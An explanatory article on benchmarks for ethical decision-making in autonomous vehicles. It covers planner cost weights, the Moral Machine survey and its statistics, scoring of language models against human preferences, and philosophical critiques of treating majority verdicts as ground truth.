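# Benchmarks for Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles

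## What autonomous vehicles decide, and what a benchmark is

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that can do all the driving without a human, at least under stated conditions. Engineers grade automation from level 0, where a human does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive under all conditions. A level 4 system can drive by itself only under certain conditions.

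A benchmark for ethical decision-making is a set of test cases and a rule for scoring a system's choices. Its makers present the score as a measure of how ethically the system behaves. Researchers have mostly built these benchmarks from trolley-style crash dilemmas, in which every option harms someone. They score a system by how closely its choices match what most people say it should do. Some have scored large language models in the same way, because engineers have proposed using these models to make driving decisions.

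### From sensors to a path

An automated driving system usually works in three stages. In perception, software turns signals from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type. In prediction, it estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, often as several possible movements with a probability for each. In planning, it selects a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering, acceleration and braking. At a crosswalk, for example, the system has to detect something at the kerb, classify it as a pedestrian, estimate whether she will step out, and slow down in time.

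An error early in this chain can make the later stages useless. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact. According to the official investigation, as recounted in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the software kept changing its classification of her, so neither prediction nor planning produced a workable way to avoid her. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) adds that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers. Leaving them out was a morally significant choice that people had made long before the crash, even though nothing in those six seconds looked like a moral dilemma.

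Planning is where trade-offs take numerical form. In a common design the planner compares many possible paths, computes a cost for each and picks the cheapest. The planner in Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, uses this sum:

$$J_{\text{path}} = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{obstacle clearance}} + w_4 J_{\text{traffic rule}}$$

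Each $J$ measures one kind of defect in a path: length, jerkiness, closeness to obstacles, or entry into an area that traffic rules prohibit. Each weight $w$ sets how much that defect counts relative to the others.

Other planners penalize more kinds of behavior. *QuAD* (2024) penalizes collisions, following too closely, leaving the lane, speeding and making little progress. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) computes the collision and distance penalties for every predicted movement of another road user and weights each by the probability of that movement. In *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), the penalty for coming too close to an obstacle grows with the vehicle's speed and with the square of the distance by which the gap falls short of the safety margin, so the same narrow gap incurs a larger penalty at 50 km/h than at 20 km/h.

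Engineers often set the weights by trial and error. The expert planner in *QuAD* uses "hand tuned costs". *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) starts from weights "found empirically" and then varies them one at a time between 0 and 1. Raising the weight on staying in the middle of the lane kept the vehicle nearer the middle but also raised the cost for closeness to obstacles. Physics does not determine how much of one to give up for the other. Whoever sets the weights decides how much closer the vehicle should pass to other people to save a passenger time, even if they don't think of this as an ethical decision.

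Planners that learn from examples have the same problem. The learning methods in *QuAD* train by imitating the expert planner, whose costs are tuned by hand. Some developers instead train a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Such a network need not contain any explicit cost weights for an outsider to inspect, which is a good reason to test its behaviour.

### How much room to leave a cyclist

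Suppose the vehicle comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. It can stay behind, squeeze past within its own lane, or break the rules by crossing the centre line to pass with a wide gap. The table lists made-up penalties for each option's delay, closeness to the cyclist and rule-breaking, with totals under three sets of weights.

| Option | Delay | Closeness | Rule-breaking | Total, equal weights | Total, rule weight tripled | Total, rule and closeness weights tripled |
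|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 | **13** |
| Squeeze past | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | **9** | 25 |
| Cross the line | 1 | 1 | 6 | **8** | 20 | 22 |

The road, the cyclist and the software are the same in all three columns; only the weights differ. With equal weights, the vehicle crosses the line. With triple weight on traffic rules, it squeezes past the cyclist, even though that change sounds cautious. It stays behind the cyclist only when closeness also gets triple weight.

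Suryana and colleagues simulated nearly this situation. With a heavy weight on traffic rules, their vehicle stopped and started behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. They then added a supervisor that scores the manoeuvre from 0 to 1 for each of three parties: the driver, who wants to arrive; the cyclist, who wants safety and comfort; and the policymaker, who wants vehicles to keep to their lane. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers replanning, and the planner may then relax the weight on the rule. The driver's score stays at 1 for the first ten seconds of close following, then decays as $e^{-0.2(t-10)}$, falling below 0.7 in under two seconds. In the simulation, the supervisor triggered replanning at 11.5 seconds. The vehicle crossed the line, passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The supervisor only detects the conflict, and Suryana and colleagues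 leave open how a planner should choose when the parties' reasons conflict. The ten-second delay and the 0.7 threshold are also value judgements, although the team drew on studies of drivers and cyclists in setting its limits.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 18 experts on automated vehicles considered a vehicle behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger will reach an important meeting on time only if the vehicle keeps up its speed. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the rule against crossing the lines. They traded off efficiency, comfort and public acceptance in more complicated ways.

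How much room the car leaves when passing other road users is a further choice. *AutonoVi* (2017) describes a planner with a higher fixed penalty for pedestrians and bicycles than for vehicles, so that the car passes them at a greater distance. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found that people do not want a planner simply to minimise the chance of a collision. They asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users, one traffic situation per person. The middle position gave the lowest collision probability, yet on average respondents moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. When the choice was between a cyclist and a car with one occupant, they gave the cyclist slightly more room, though the difference was statistically weak (p = 0.088). As the number of people in that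 car rose, respondents moved closer to the cyclist. The instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved, so cyclists' greater vulnerability, the usual reason for giving them extra space, did not apply.

Companies have worked on the same trade-offs. Krügel and Uhl describe patents from Google and Waymo, its successor in this field, in which the software multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability and adds up the results. Who sets the magnitudes remains open. The Google patent *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Lombrozo and Teller, 2015) applies a risk penalty to manoeuvres that would improve the sensors' information. A patent is evidence of what a company considered, but much weaker evidence of what its cars do.

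### From the trolley to the car

Most ethical benchmarks for driving start from a philosophical thought experiment rather than the overtaking case. In a 1967 essay on abortion, Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who must choose between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one. She asked why steering towards the one seems permissible when, in other cases, killing one person to save five seems plainly wrong. She proposed that a duty not to harm normally outweighs a duty to help. Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the puzzle in 1976 and named it the "trolley problem". In a famous variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. This would also kill one person to save five, but most people refuse to do it. Philosophers compare such cases to find the feature that changes the judgement.

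Writers apply the trolley problem to cars by replacing the trolley with the vehicle and the driver with the vehicle's software. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff asked participants in six online studies about cars that must either run over pedestrians or sacrifice their own passenger. Participants approved of cars that sacrifice the passenger for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but they preferred a car for themselves that protects its passengers at all costs.

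*Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a case in which a bicycle suddenly enters the vehicle's lane, and the car must either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. The choice there is about who is harmed. When a vehicle overtakes a cyclist, almost every option ends with nobody hurt, and the planner is distributing small risks, delay and discomfort.

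### Benchmark, ground truth and proxy

LaCroix defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric. The dataset supplies the test cases, and the metric converts a system's performance on them into a number. Most metrics also need a ground truth, the answers the benchmark counts as correct.

Image classification is the easy case. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with a label for each, and the usual metric, top-1 accuracy, is the share of photographs for which the system's first guess $\hat{y}_i$ equals the label $y_i$:

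$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

A system that scores 85% has labeled 85 of every 100 pictures correctly. The people who wrote the reference labels can make mistakes, but whether the label "bicycle" is correct depends on what is in the picture, and anyone can check it by looking.

The same formula can be applied to crash dilemmas, with descriptions of crashes in place of photographs and "swerve" or "stay" as the labels. The result is again a percentage, but researchers cannot find the correct label by looking at the dilemma again, as they can with a photograph. They have instead used surveys such as the Moral Machine, an online collection of people's choices in crash dilemmas. LaCroix describes such survey data as a proxy for moral facts. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly, as an exam grade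 stands in for knowledge of chemistry. Proxies are acceptable in principle, but LaCroix asks that they represent the real target and that researchers know what they are actually measuring.

Psychologists and educational testers distinguish several kinds of test validity, which a driving test can illustrate. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure, here the ability to drive. Content validity is how fully the test cases cover that property, so a driving test consisting only of parallel parking would have little of it. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later performance, such as a new driver's crashes in the first year. Ecological validity is how closely the test conditions resemble those in which the ability will matter, so a test on a busy street has more of it than one in an empty car park. Consequential validity is how acceptable the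 effects of using the test are, including its effects on what learners practise.

### What a good score might mean

On one view, the majority-agreement standard, a system is ethically competent to the degree that its choices match those most people prefer. If that view is right, a system's high score on a well-made survey benchmark is nearly all the evidence of its ethical competence one could ask for.

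Vehicles can make the same acceptable choice for different reasons. If two vehicles leave a cyclist the same gap, one may have a planner that penalizes endangering cyclists, while the other's planner strongly favors the middle of the lane, which happens to produce the same gap on a wide road. A test on that road would score them equally, but they could behave quite differently on a narrower one. Philosophers use "moral competence" to mean the ability to reach acceptable choices because of the morally relevant considerations, and choices on one kind of road are weak evidence of it.

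Safety is the simplest of several alternatives to majority agreement. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, start from the agreed goal that autonomous cars should save lives, which also opens the German ethics code for automated vehicles. Safety is measured by metrics such as injury crashes per million miles. A related standard is a reference driver, a defined human or model driver whose conduct the system must match or exceed. Suryana and colleagues cite the "competent and careful" driver models in United Nations guidelines.

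Others look at who bears the risk. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines four principles in its risk cost: keep total risk low, spread it evenly, protect whoever is worst off, and give less consideration to road users who are responsible for the danger. Testers can also have people rate ordinary driving, including the overtaking of the cyclist, or check the same manoeuvre against traffic law and the developer's written requirements. The double yellow line matters much more in that check than it did to the 18 experts.

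## How agreement with human majorities is scored

The human answers used for these scores usually come from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their collaborators opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

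### One choice, nine factors

Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. If the car stays on course, it kills one group, and if it swerves, it kills another. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of the two outcomes. Each group has one to five characters, whom the software draws from twenty types, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Everyone in the group the car hits is certain to die, and there is no doubt about who is in each group.

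A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each factor. The thirteenth is entirely random. In every dilemma the software also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. One visitor might see three girls in the car and three elderly women crossing the road, while another might see the same six characters with the girls crossing on a red light. About 26 million different dilemmas are possible. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can estimate the effect of age, for example, separately from the effect of jaywalking.

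### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues summarise the choices with a quantity from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one feature of the group changes:

$$\text{AMCE}_l = \sum_{t}\Big(E[Y \mid T_l = t_1,\, T_{-l} = t] - E[Y \mid T_l = t_0,\, T_{-l} = t]\Big)\,p(t)$$

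$Y$ is 1 if the respondent spares the group and 0 if not. $T_l$ is the feature of interest, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ are two values of it, such as young and elderly. $T_{-l}$ stands for everything else in the dilemma, including the other group, and $p(t)$ is the probability of each combination $t$ of those other features. So the formula holds everything else fixed, compares how often people spare the young with how often they spare the elderly, and averages the difference over all the combinations. When the software randomises each feature independently of the rest, the estimate is just a difference between two proportions:

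$$\widehat{\text{AMCE}}_{\text{age}} = \frac{\text{young groups spared}}{\text{young groups shown}} - \frac{\text{elderly groups spared}}{\text{elderly groups shown}}$$

An AMCE can be converted into the size of the majority. In the age dilemmas, a younger group always faces an older one and exactly one of them survives, so the proportions of cases in which each group is spared add up to 1. An AMCE of $a$ then means that respondents chose the favoured side in $(1+a)/2$ of cases. The global AMCE for age is 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The AMCE for staying on course is 0.06, so they chose to stay on course 53% of the time.

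Awad and colleagues plot the nine global values in a chart and give those two as numbers in the text. The table keeps the chart's order, from strongest to weakest, and adds their description of each preference.

| Factor | Less favoured | More favoured | Global AMCE | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets | Humans | above 0.49 | strong |
| Number | Fewer characters | More characters | above 0.49 | strong |
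| Age | Elderly | Young | 0.49 | strong |
| Law | Crossing illegally | Crossing legally | between 0.06 and 0.49 | moderate |
| Social status | Homeless people | Executives | between 0.06 and 0.49 | weaker but clear |
| Fitness | Large people | Athletes | between 0.06 and 0.49 | weaker but clear |
| Gender | Males | Females | between 0.06 and 0.49 | weak |
| Relation to vehicle | Passengers | Pedestrians | between 0.06 and 0.49 | weak |
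| Intervention | Swerving | Staying on course | 0.06 | weak |

These values depend on the set of dilemmas as well as on the respondents. Passengers can't jaywalk, so the researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals. They based the value for social status on homeless people and executives, leaving out dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals. The main results also exclude a small number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men. Awad and colleagues expect that including these dilemmas with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and increase the effects of law, intervention and relation to the vehicle.

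The global values also average over people who disagree. Among the 492,921 respondents who completed a demographic survey, some preferences varied in strength with age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, but none reversed. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by their nine AMCEs. In the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, respondents favoured the young much less than elsewhere. In the "Southern" cluster, mainly Latin America and countries with French influence, they favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. The "Western" cluster includes North America and much of Europe.

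Respondents in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status, and those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people who cross illegally. Anyone scoring a system against "human preferences" therefore has to choose whose preferences to use, and most have used the global average. Awad and colleagues warn that their respondents selected themselves and that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. They also say they do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

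### Turning the survey into a decision rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from the Moral Machine, which was built to study people, to make decisions automatically. Several of them had also helped make the Moral Machine. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. They intended the system only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

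Their method first describes each outcome as a list of 23 numbers, $x$. The list records the number of victims of each of the twenty character types, the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter $i$ has a matching list of weights, $\beta_i$, and the voter's score for an outcome is the weighted sum $\beta_i^\top x$. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) illustrates such weights with two imaginary voters. Both put a negative weight on the number of lives sacrificed. One puts a positive weight on sacrificing pedestrians, and so would rather sacrifice them than passengers, while the other puts a negative weight on it.

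The software has to find each voter's weights from the voter's answers. It assumes that people are somewhat inconsistent, so that the scores fix only a probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $z$:

$$P(x \succ_i z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i^\top (x - z)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84%. The software picks the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

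A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the next step combines them into one by averaging the weights:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

When a new dilemma arises, the system uses this summary model to hold a vote, which amounts to choosing the outcome with the highest $\bar{\beta}^\top x$. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in their model, this outcome would be among the winners under a wide class of voting rules. A rule belongs to the class if it treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because voters have moved it up their rankings. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The finished system scores outcomes with a weighted sum, as an ordinary path planner's cost function does, but its weights come from a survey rather than an engineer's trial and error.

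Averaging the weights can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose three voters face outcomes A and B. For two of them A scores 1 point higher than B, and for the third B scores 3 points higher than A. The first two would each choose A with 84% probability, and the third would almost never choose it, so A's expected share of the vote is about 56% and A wins. But the average gap is $(1 + 1 - 3)/3$, or a third of a point in favour of B, so the summary model chooses B, because the third voter's extreme weights shift the average more than the other two voters' moderate weights combined.

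Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this kind of mismatch occurs. In 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These figures are high, but they only measure agreement between models. The team could not check the system against the actual voters, because nobody knows what they would collectively choose in a new dilemma.

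The models of individual voters may also be rough. Voters gave about 14 answers each on average, fewer than the 23 weights the software had to estimate. In simulations with only ten features, the software picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. They also cite later work that improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution.

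Later papers have replaced individual voters with countries. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one preference model per country and uses these models as voters over 100 rounds. For comparison, it trains a single combined model on an equal number of answers from each country, but this model did not give each country's views roughly proportional influence. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses the Moral Machine in this way and represents each country with 24 weights.

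### Scoring language models by distance

A benchmark uses human preferences to score another system's choices, whereas the voting system uses them to make choices. Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology developed the usual procedure for language models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024). He and Muhammad Ahmad extended it in a 2025 study, which found that larger models' choices agreed more closely with people's but covered few such models. The largest version so far is Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

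A program generates dilemmas in words from the same nine factors and asks the model to choose. From the model's choices Takemoto computes nine AMCEs, exactly as for people. The score is the preference distance $D$, the straight-line distance between the model's nine values and the nine global human values:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{9}\big(a_l^{\text{model}} - a_l^{\text{human}}\big)^2}$$

A model that reproduces all nine human values scores 0, and higher scores mean worse agreement. Gaps of the same size count equally for every factor. A model that favours humans over pets by 0.3 less than people do gets the same penalty as one that favours executives over homeless people by 0.3 more.

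A model gets a low $D$ by reproducing how divided people are, so always siding with the majority can score badly. People spared the younger group about 75% of the time, which gives a human AMCE of 0.49. A model that always spares the younger group has an AMCE of 1, which is 0.51 from the human value, so it scores slightly worse than a model that ignores age, whose AMCE of 0 is 0.49 away. The effect is much larger where opinion is nearly even. A model that always stays on course agrees with the majority but lies 0.94 from the human value, while one that stays or swerves at random lies only 0.06 from it. $D$ is therefore an imperfect measure of agreement with the majority, because it compares distributions of choices, and a car's single decision can't match a distribution.

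### Bigger models, smaller distance

Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most configurations judged 10,000 dilemmas each. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged 5,000 because they take longer. Larger models came closer to the human values, and the best-fitting curve was a power law in model size $S$:

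$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Multiplying the parameter count $S$ by 10 multiplies the distance $D$ by $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$, a reduction of about 21%. Multiplying $S$ by 100 reduces $D$ by about 37%. Halving $D$ takes a factor of $2^{10}$, or roughly a thousand times the parameters. The largest model in the study is about 3,700 times the size of the smallest, and over that range the curve falls by a little more than half.

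In this fit, size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of $D$ ($R^2$ = 0.50). A curve in which $D$ falls by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in size fits almost as well ($R^2$ = 0.47), so the data only weakly favor this law over that alternative. The evidence is much stronger that larger models tend to score closer to people (rank correlation −0.73). The sizes of commercial models such as GPT and Claude are estimates, because the companies do not publish them.

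Reasoning also helped, mostly in small models. By Takemoto's fitted coefficients, $D$ would be about 30% lower for a reasoning model with 1 billion parameters than for a standard model of the same size, but only about 9% lower at 100 billion parameters. Release date made no detectable difference after controlling for size and model family. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference, and it does not cover models from 2026.

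Takemoto describes these results as showing more than agreement. He begins the abstract by stating that autonomous systems increasingly require "moral judgment capabilities". In the discussion, he concludes that scale predicts those capabilities in language models, and he treats a smaller $D$ as progress towards "human-level performance". But he measured only $D$, so inferring capability from closeness also requires assuming the majority-agreement standard, which needs its own argument. Takemoto is more careful in the limitations section, where he writes that alignment in the study means correspondence with the aggregate human preferences and does not refer to a universal moral standard. He adds that researchers have yet to test whether a smaller distance brings better moral judgement in practice.

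### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked whether a model's agreement with people depends on the language of the question. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages, and presented each version twice, swapping the order of the two groups. They ran 19 models on the resulting 98,440 test items, which they call MultiTP.

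MultiTP covers the six factors that concern the characters and leaves out intervention, law and relation to the vehicle. For each factor, the team records the share of cases, $p$, in which the model spares the default side, such as humans or the young. The misalignment score is again a straight-line distance, between the model's six shares and people's, and runs from 0 to $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. Since an AMCE in a two-way choice equals $2p - 1$, a gap in shares is half as large as the same gap in AMCEs. A misalignment of 0.6 would be a distance of 1.2 on Takemoto's scale for the same six factors, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

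Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points on each factor, which is not close agreement. Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion parameters, yet it came closer to people than Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2 72B did. This is compatible with Takemoto's trend, which leaves half the variation unexplained, but it shows that size can be a poor guide to how any one model scores.

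GPT-4o Mini had the worst score. Jin and colleagues explain that it tended to give all-or-nothing answers where people are divided. For example, it spared humans over pets every time, which worsened its score because some respondents chose the pets. Many people would consider the model's answer better, and the German ethics code for automated vehicles also puts human life above animal life.

The scores varied with language, but for most models they did not correlate significantly with the number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Answers also depended somewhat on wording. When the team paraphrased the questions in five ways for two of the Llama models, at least four of the five versions produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases.

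Models often refuse to answer questions about which group a car should save, and newer models refuse more often. Jin and colleagues therefore ended each prompt with the start of an answer, which stated that if the car had to decide, it should save one of the two groups, and left the model to complete the sentence. Some of the preferences in the results are therefore ones the models would not have expressed without this prompt. Refusing to rank people by gender or status might be a defensible moral response, but the metric cannot credit it. The researchers use the Moral Machine data as the ground truth for alignment, but state that the data describe human responses and do not prescribe how systems should act.

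### Training a driving component on human feedback

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a component that could one day be part of a driving system. When braking can no longer prevent a collision, it takes over and either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. They trained it on 160 written-up scenarios and tested it on another 40. Each scenario is coded as 40 numbers, such as speed, passenger count and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The scenarios use features from the driving simulator CARLA, but the component has not yet driven a simulated car.

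The team tested two ethical rules. Under the utilitarian rule, the correct action is the one that kills the fewest pedestrians. Under what they call the Kantian rule, the correct action is always to stay on course, on the grounds that swerving into someone uses that person as a means. A written codebook gives the correct action for every scenario, and the team measured success as accuracy against it.

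Human feedback entered through the training. Two college students with no background in ethical theory looked at pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned to predict their preferences by assigning each action a score $R$, with the probability of preferring A to B given by

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The component then learned by trial and error to choose actions with a high total reward. The total weighted the learned human preferences at 0.7 and a fixed set of safety constraints at 0.3. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use to make chatbots behave as people want.

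Under the Kantian rule, the component reliably learned to stay on course. A program that ignored the scenario would do equally well, so Mbrice and colleagues treat this result only as a check that the training works. Under the utilitarian rule, the component reached 42.5% accuracy on the test scenarios. When the team trained it directly on the fixed reward, without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

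Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the component accurately learned this preference. Takemoto counts agreement with human preferences as success, but on this reading Mbrice and colleagues count the same agreement as an error whenever it departs from the rule. The same choices could therefore make a component do well on Takemoto's benchmark and fail this one.

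The evidence for that reading is weak, however. Swerving left was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and the component trained on human feedback never chose it. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why it would avoid one direction. It is also unclear why self-sacrifice would count as a mistake, since the codebook's utilitarian label counts only pedestrian deaths, and sacrificing the passenger to save pedestrians would often satisfy it. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preference data, which could cause the same failure without any moral preference. They caution that their findings describe these two raters and may not hold for people in general.

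## Whether a majority's verdict can serve as the right answer

A small preference distance shows that a system chooses much as people do. Calling the system ethically competent on that basis takes an argument, which for the majority-agreement standard runs roughly like this:

1. In a crash dilemma, one option is ethically better than the other.
2. The option most people prefer is the better one, or very probably is.
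3. Surveys such as the Moral Machine record what most people prefer.
4. A system that picks the better options in crash dilemmas is ethically competent.

So the more closely a system's choices match the survey, the more ethically competent it is.

Researchers rarely state this argument in full, but some come close. LaCroix cites a 2017 paper by Sütfeld and colleagues, who suggest that models of ethics for autonomous vehicles should aim to match the decisions humans make in the same context. The argument needs all four premises, and philosophers have mostly attacked the first two.

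### Whether crash dilemmas have right answers

LaCroix rejects the first premise because philosophers use dilemmas as thought experiments to draw conclusions about a different subject. They describe a scenario, ask a question about it, work out a result, and apply that result to the subject they have in mind. Foot's subject was abortion, and she wrote about trams because people have fewer fixed opinions about them.

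On this account, the conclusion is that if you would divert the tram but not push the man off the footbridge, a certain principle explains why. It does not follow that diverting the tram is right. A reader with different intuitions has neither made a mistake nor refuted Foot. LaCroix adds that responses to moral dilemmas vary widely between societies and periods.

LaCroix compares the trolley problem with Gettier cases, which philosophers use to study knowledge. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet most philosophers feel she does not know the time. He points out that the example works only because philosophers share this reaction, so it reveals more about philosophers than about knowledge. By the same reasoning, 40 million answers to crash dilemmas are evidence about the people who answered.

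LaCroix argues that using survey answers to moral dilemmas to verify a machine's ethics is a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. To verify a system, a tester needs to know the correct output in advance, but philosophers design dilemmas as tools for inquiry, with no right answer. A tester who marks a system "correct" on a dilemma is using survey data in place of moral facts, and has measured only how far the system agrees, on average, with a group of people.

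The claim that dilemmas have no right answer is stronger than LaCroix's argument supports. He moves from saying that a dilemma has no clear solution to saying that it is difficult by design, but mathematics exam problems can be difficult by design and still have answers. Many philosophers believe the trolley problem has a right answer too, although they disagree about what it is. LaCroix himself allows, in a footnote, that dilemmas could validate a system if someone had established that a utility calculus was the correct moral theory. His argument therefore shows that there is no agreed answer key, though a correct one may still exist. For a benchmark, this is nearly as damaging as having no right answers, because testers still have no key to mark against.

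The objection also applies to some survey items more than others. In some Moral Machine scenarios, the car must kill either a person or a dog, and most people would not call that a dilemma.

### Which dilemmas could have an answer key

In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) accept part of this criticism but still want to use dilemmas as benchmarks. They divide the dilemmas into three classes.

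Philosophers' dilemmas expose the weak points of moral theories. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy person and use her organs to save five patients. Counting lives alone would justify this as well as diverting the trolley, but far fewer people accept the surgeon's killing. Bjørgen and colleagues consider such cases less interesting as benchmarks, because nobody expects an AI system to compare moral theories. Its developers will have chosen a theory for it, or it will have learned to tell ethical options apart in some other way.

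Common-sense dilemmas are easy for people but not for machines. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, a system has to choose between baking its user a cake and killing him. The system has no basis for choosing the cake until someone programs or trains it to distinguish the two.

Machine-specific dilemmas arise only when the decision-maker is artificial. For example, terrorists have hijacked lorries and driven them into crowds. A driving system could prevent this by taking control whenever the driver is about to hit people. But anyone could then stop a lorry by standing in front of it, and a group could overpower the driver once it stopped, so the system would have to decide when to take over.

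Only the common-sense class has a ground truth. Bjørgen and colleagues look for it through "reflective equilibrium", which they describe as searching the various moral theories for an unambiguously moral option, where one exists. Killing a user who could have had a cake is wrong under every serious theory, so a tester can mark that choice wrong without deciding which theory is true. The tester doesn't need a survey either, though most respondents would almost certainly agree.

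The lorry case has no comparable answer. How readily the system should take over depends partly on how often attacks and robberies happen and how much weight each deserves. Bjørgen and colleagues suggest that a system's choice would show which ethical approach its developers had built in, which is useful when the software is a trade secret. They also want such cases to indicate how good a system is at ethical reasoning, but a tester could only judge that by knowing which choice was better.

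Their own notation illustrates the gap. In the "tunnel dilemma", which they take from Jason Millar, a child trips in front of a narrow tunnel and the car can't stop. It can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill Sarah, its passenger. They code each option for eight features, among them harm to the user, harm to another person, damage to property and violation of the user's autonomy:

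- Drive straight: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- Swerve: (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)

The first list records harm to the child, and the second records harm to Sarah and to property. Both record that the car has taken the decision away from Sarah. The lists do not determine which option is better. Bjørgen and colleagues acknowledge that the system also needs a formal version of an ethical theory to do that, but they do not choose one. In their conclusion, they nevertheless allow philosophers' dilemmas back in as a way to showcase a system's advanced abilities, without explaining how to score the answers.

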